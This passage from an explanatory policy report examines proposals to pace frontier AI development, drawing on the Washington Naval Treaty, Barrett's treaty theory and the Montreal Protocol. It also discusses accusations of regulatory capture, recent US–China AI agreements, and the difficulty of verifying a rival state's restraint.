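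Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. A company can bear the cost of assessing its own risks, paying for an audit and admitting evaluators, and Anthropic had largely done these things already. A company acting alone would find the speed limits much harder to keep. A law would therefore make the most difference to the last two elements, which Congress was also furthest from adopting.

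### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

Critics have accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that his warnings of doom conveniently hurt his competitors. Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

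Rules can protect a leading company in two main ways. One is by imposing compliance costs. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of its revenue on the test, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Amodei's June plan answers much of this objection because it covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If the threshold is high enough, any company that reaches it has already spent far more than $20 million on training.

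The speed limit itself could also entrench Anthropic. Suppose a leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and a rule halves the speed at which both can improve their models. The rival now needs four months to reach the leader's current level, so the rule has doubled the leader's head start. If the rule instead slows only work beyond today's most capable model, the rival can catch up to that model at full speed. It then reaches every later level two months after the leader, as it would have without the rule. Whether a speed limit entrenches Anthropic therefore depends on how Congress writes it. A limit on AI that automates its own research could restrain Anthropic early, since the company told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for such research.

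Amodei would accept tests run by either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Private evaluators could move faster, but they might depend on the companies they judge for access or income. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* objected that a bill drafted by the company would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. SB 53 defines a catastrophe with similar figures, so the threshold is hardly a special favour to Anthropic. The concentration of power in one department is the more serious concern, given the unexplained withdrawal in June.

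The proposed rules may be good even if the accusation of self-interest is true. The theory of collective action predicts that a company will ask for a common rule it would gain from, whether or not the rule is also good for the public. Consumer groups with no AI models to sell have also asked for compulsory standards, but they want the government to write them, which would remove much of the opportunity for capture that worries Amodei's critics.

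### Releases since the calls to slow down

AI companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's announcement, describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. All three companies had signed the accord, and their leaders had supported Amodei's call.

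Some restraint did occur. Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models in November, and OpenAI's second pause ran into October.

The releases are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they look, because a company may have trained a model it releases in November before anyone called for a slowdown. A slower pace would show up first in training, where outsiders can see little. Amodei had also warned in September that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. But neither he nor the accord specified a maximum speed, so a developer can release four models in seven weeks and say that it is pacing itself, and outsiders have no number to check that claim against.

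## Agreements between states: naval limits, ozone and the US–China talks

A speed limit for AI set by Congress would not bind a developer in China that neither works nor sells in the United States. No authority stands above states. International courts can usually hear a case only if the governments involved have accepted their jurisdiction, and a state can leave most treaties by giving notice. A treaty between rivals therefore has to be self-enforcing.

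### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large and very expensive battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties scrapped dozens of ships, some of them unfinished.

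The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors or penalties, but it held because each government expected to do worse without it. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one because an unrestricted race would probably have left Japan further behind. The Americans and British also agreed not to strengthen many of their Pacific bases, which made it harder for them to use their larger fleets near Japan.

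Competition soon moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not how many a country could have, so the navies built cruisers up to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit the number of cruisers and failed. France and Italy declined to attend, and Britain and the United States could not agree on a number. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the cruisers of Britain, the United States and Japan. A treaty that limited only the computing power used to train AI models could have the same weakness, because developers would put more effort into better algorithms or let finished models compute for longer before they answer.

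Navies could count each other's ships but not weigh them, so Japan and Italy could both build cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit while declaring that they complied. The extra weight gave them only a small advantage. Battleships took years to build, often in shipyards that foreigners could observe, so rivals had time to respond to a serious breach. An AI developer can finish a training run in months, in a building that looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

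By the early 1930s, officers who wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones dominated the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and under the treaty's terms that notice ended the treaty for all five countries two years later. The other countries could not make Japan keep to a ratio that its leaders no longer thought was in its interest.

Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of ships and guns but not the total size of each fleet, and its "escalator clause" let a party exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, so they invoked the clause and in June raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and it displaced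 more than 60,000 tons.

The clause worked much like the competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks, except that the three governments consulted each other and agreed on a new limit, while each AI company decides for itself how far to lower its safeguards. The governments also acted when a country refused to answer, without waiting for proof of what they suspected. This kept that country from outgunning them by hiding what it was doing, but it would also have let them build larger ships if their suspicion had been wrong.

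### Barrett's two conditions

The economist Scott Barrett's theory of treaties concerns the conflict between strict terms and wide membership. In 1994 he defined an environmental treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The members choose what is best for them as a group and reconsider if one of them leaves.

Suppose ten states can each cut their pollution at a cost of 4, and each cut is worth 1.5 to every state. If three states sign a treaty to make the cut, each receives 4.5, a net gain of 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each receive only 3, less than the cost of cutting, so they stop, and the state that left loses its gain of 0.5. A state outside the treaty receives 4.5 without cutting. If it joined as a fourth member, it would receive 6 at a cost of 4, a net gain of only 2, so it stays out. The treaty is therefore stable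 with three members out of ten.

The table repeats the calculation for less valuable cuts.

| Value of one cut to each state | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain to the ten states | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 33 | 110 |

Nearly every state joins an agreement when cooperation achieves little, but few join when it would achieve the most. A member stays because the others might give up their cuts if it left. If the cuts are very valuable, the others will continue without it, so it can leave and still enjoy most of the benefit.

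In a race, Barrett's problem of participation may be less serious than the problem of detection. When the five developers in the earlier example competed for a prize, no group smaller than all five gained from restraint. If the race between the United States and China is similar, neither would keep restraining itself after the other left the treaty. Leaving openly would therefore end the treaty and gain little, so a state that wanted to race would do better to stay in and cheat.

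### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and world production of CFCs has almost ended. Barrett attributed much of this success to the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted imports of their products containing CFCs.

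Suppose that trade between any two of the ten states is worth 0.8 to each of them, that each state's cut is worth 1.5 to every state, and that members stop trading with outsiders. If the other nine have joined, a state that stays out gets 13.5 from their cuts but loses 7.2 in trade, which leaves it with 6.3. If it joins, it gets 11. Without the trade ban, it would get 13.5 by staying out.

The trade ban backfires if too few states have joined, because a member then loses most of its trading partners. In this example, a state gains by joining only if at least seven others have already joined. Trade restrictions therefore turn the collective-action problem into an assurance problem, which a minimum membership requirement can solve. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

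Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat, since a ban reduces their own trade too. With CFCs, they had a commercial reason to do so, because without the trade restrictions production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undercut the members' own industries.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Such payments can benefit the states that make them. If a poor state values its own cut at 0.5 and the cut costs it 4, it needs a payment of at least 3.5 to take part. If nine richer states each value that cut at 1.5, they gain 13.5 in total, well above the 3.5 needed.

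It is hard to say how much these measures contributed to the success. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts anyway, out of self-interest. American officials had estimated that the benefits to the United States so far exceeded the costs that it would gain even by acting alone. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which they could sell to the same customers. An AI developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell, and a country that keeps developing AI might gain a military lead, whereas one that kept making CFCs gained an export business.

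Scientists can also detect violations of the treaty by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Atmospheric measurements can't detect whether a country has trained an AI model in secret.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

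Until the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. Trade officials took the next step in September 2026, when the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

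At the end of the visit, the Chinese side published a list of eight results. The seventh was a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same two measures and said the countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), although the Chinese list called it AI.

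The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and called this a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Term | Announced | Form |
|---|---|---|
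| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September | Written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written statements by both governments |
| AI should stay under human control | September and November | Xi's own remarks, in China's written account of the November meeting |
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | November | Trump's remarks, without details |
| Humans involved in military decisions | November | Bessent's interview |

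China's account of the November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together but mentions no military agreement. Bessent left the agreement's scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target might break the first rule but comply with the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

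The incident channel is also vague, even though it is in writing. Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models is involved in a serious incident, but nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government cannot warn of an incident it does not know about. OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own tests, so a channel between the governments would have carried no warning during the attack.

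None of these terms limits what either country may develop. Barrett's theory predicts that states will find such agreements easy, because each side wants to control its own weapons and to hear about the other's accidents. The terms could still matter if they let officials get to know each other before a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

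Trump had meanwhile told the Shenzhen meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Another dialogue on AI was due in November, but neither government appears to have published any terms from it by early December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

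### Would limits at home hand China the lead?

The most common objection to slowing American developers is that Chinese ones would overtake them. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown but warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead could seriously endanger national security. Bessent argued that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used for cyberattacks.

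How much a country can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of the lead and on its rival's speed. Suppose American developers lead by the amount of progress they make in six months at full speed. The last column of the table shows how much later they reach the same level of capability than they would at full speed. This delay is the extra time safety researchers get.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China catches up | Extra time for safety by then |
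|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | Full | 6 | 6 months |
| 50% | Full | 12 | 6 months |
| 80% | Full | 30 | 6 months |
| 50% | 80% | 20 | 10 months |
| 80% | 80% | Never | Grows by a month every five months |

If China advances at full American speed, a six-month lead gives American developers time for six months of extra safety work, however they spread it out. A partial slowdown gives them longer to negotiate before the lead is gone, but no more time for safety work. If China advances more slowly, the same lead gives them more time for safety work. If it advances at only 80 per cent of full American speed, the Americans could slow to that speed permanently and keep their lead.

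China may well develop AI more slowly, since it has fewer advanced chips. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, attributed the American lead mainly to better access to computing power, but warned that the lead may not last because China is determined to catch up. Chinese developers also learn from what American ones publish and release, so a slower American frontier would probably slow them a little too. But a rival that can steal the leader's models can erase the lead. Using up a lead safely through a slowdown therefore requires good security and a reliable estimate of the lead's size.

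Another reply is that China restrains its own developers. Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that a standards committee has added preventing loss of control to its principles for AI safety. But the committee's framework is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues say that measures to prevent catastrophes are underdeveloped. These steps suggest that Chinese officials worry about the same dangers, but they are much weaker evidence that the officials would hold back a leading model because of them. Goldstein suspects that China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage. If so, Chinese officials might welcome an agreement that restrained both countries, but they would have a strong incentive to evade it.

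### A danger to both countries

An AI that escaped human control would threaten China as much as the United States. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that its model of two competing firms might also apply to the United States and China. Governments differ from the firms in ways that mostly favour restraint. In the model, the firms consider only their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered some of the harm to society. A government has to care about at least some of that harm because its own citizens would die.

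Military rivals also give up less by slowing down together, because countries that mostly gain at each other's expense benefit little from advancing together. In the earlier worked example, a rival's progress at full speed reduced the growth of a firm's profits by 0.06 a month, and the firms preferred joint pacing once the hazard reached 2 per cent a month. If the reduction were 0.09, they would prefer it at 0.5 per cent. But each would still join a race that the other had started unless the hazard exceeded 5 per cent, as before. Two bitter rivals can therefore race even when both would prefer to slow down, because neither is confident that the other will.

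The objection about China is therefore partly a question of trust. A government has good reason to offer restraint if it thinks China is also racing out of fear and it can check whether China holds back in return, but it has little to gain from the offer if it is sure China will race regardless.

### Checking on a rival state

Goldstein notes that Anthropic, which proposed a verified slowdown in June, compared the task with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other. Anthropic warned that such arrangements took decades to build and said, "We don't have that long." The treaty itself ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile.

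Inspectors could count some parts of AI development. A few companies design the advanced chips it needs, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Goldstein therefore argues that enforcing a pause would require monitoring the chip supply chain. But counting chips is less informative than counting battleships, because a developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

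The count would also have to be very accurate. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips and a country has 2 million. The country could hide the run by concealing or misreporting 5 per cent of its chips. If better algorithms halved the number needed every year, 1.25 per cent would be enough two years later. Inspectors would then have to examine what the chips were doing, and governments and companies would fear that they were also collecting secrets. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI, a request that implies the tools are not ready.

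Some researchers have proposed that each country could deter the other from racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy its data centres. This would provide a penalty without any authority above the two states, but a government would still have to detect a secret project before it could attack it. The threat would also give both countries a reason to hide their data centres, and a mistaken accusation could start a war.

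### Chips as a reason to join

The ozone treaty used access to trade as a reward for joining, and access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose. The United States and its allies could sell more chips to countries that accepted limits and inspections and none to countries that refused.

Current American chip restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they give China no reason to accept limits, because it cannot escape the restrictions by being more careful with AI. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the best China can buy under licence. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including on chips in foreign data centres from which Chinese customers rent computing power. The chip dispute was still unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,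 tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Offering to relax US export controls on chips in return for verified restraint would be risky, because the chips would help China catch up if it later broke the agreement. The offer may also be losing its value as an incentive. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will have much less to offer.
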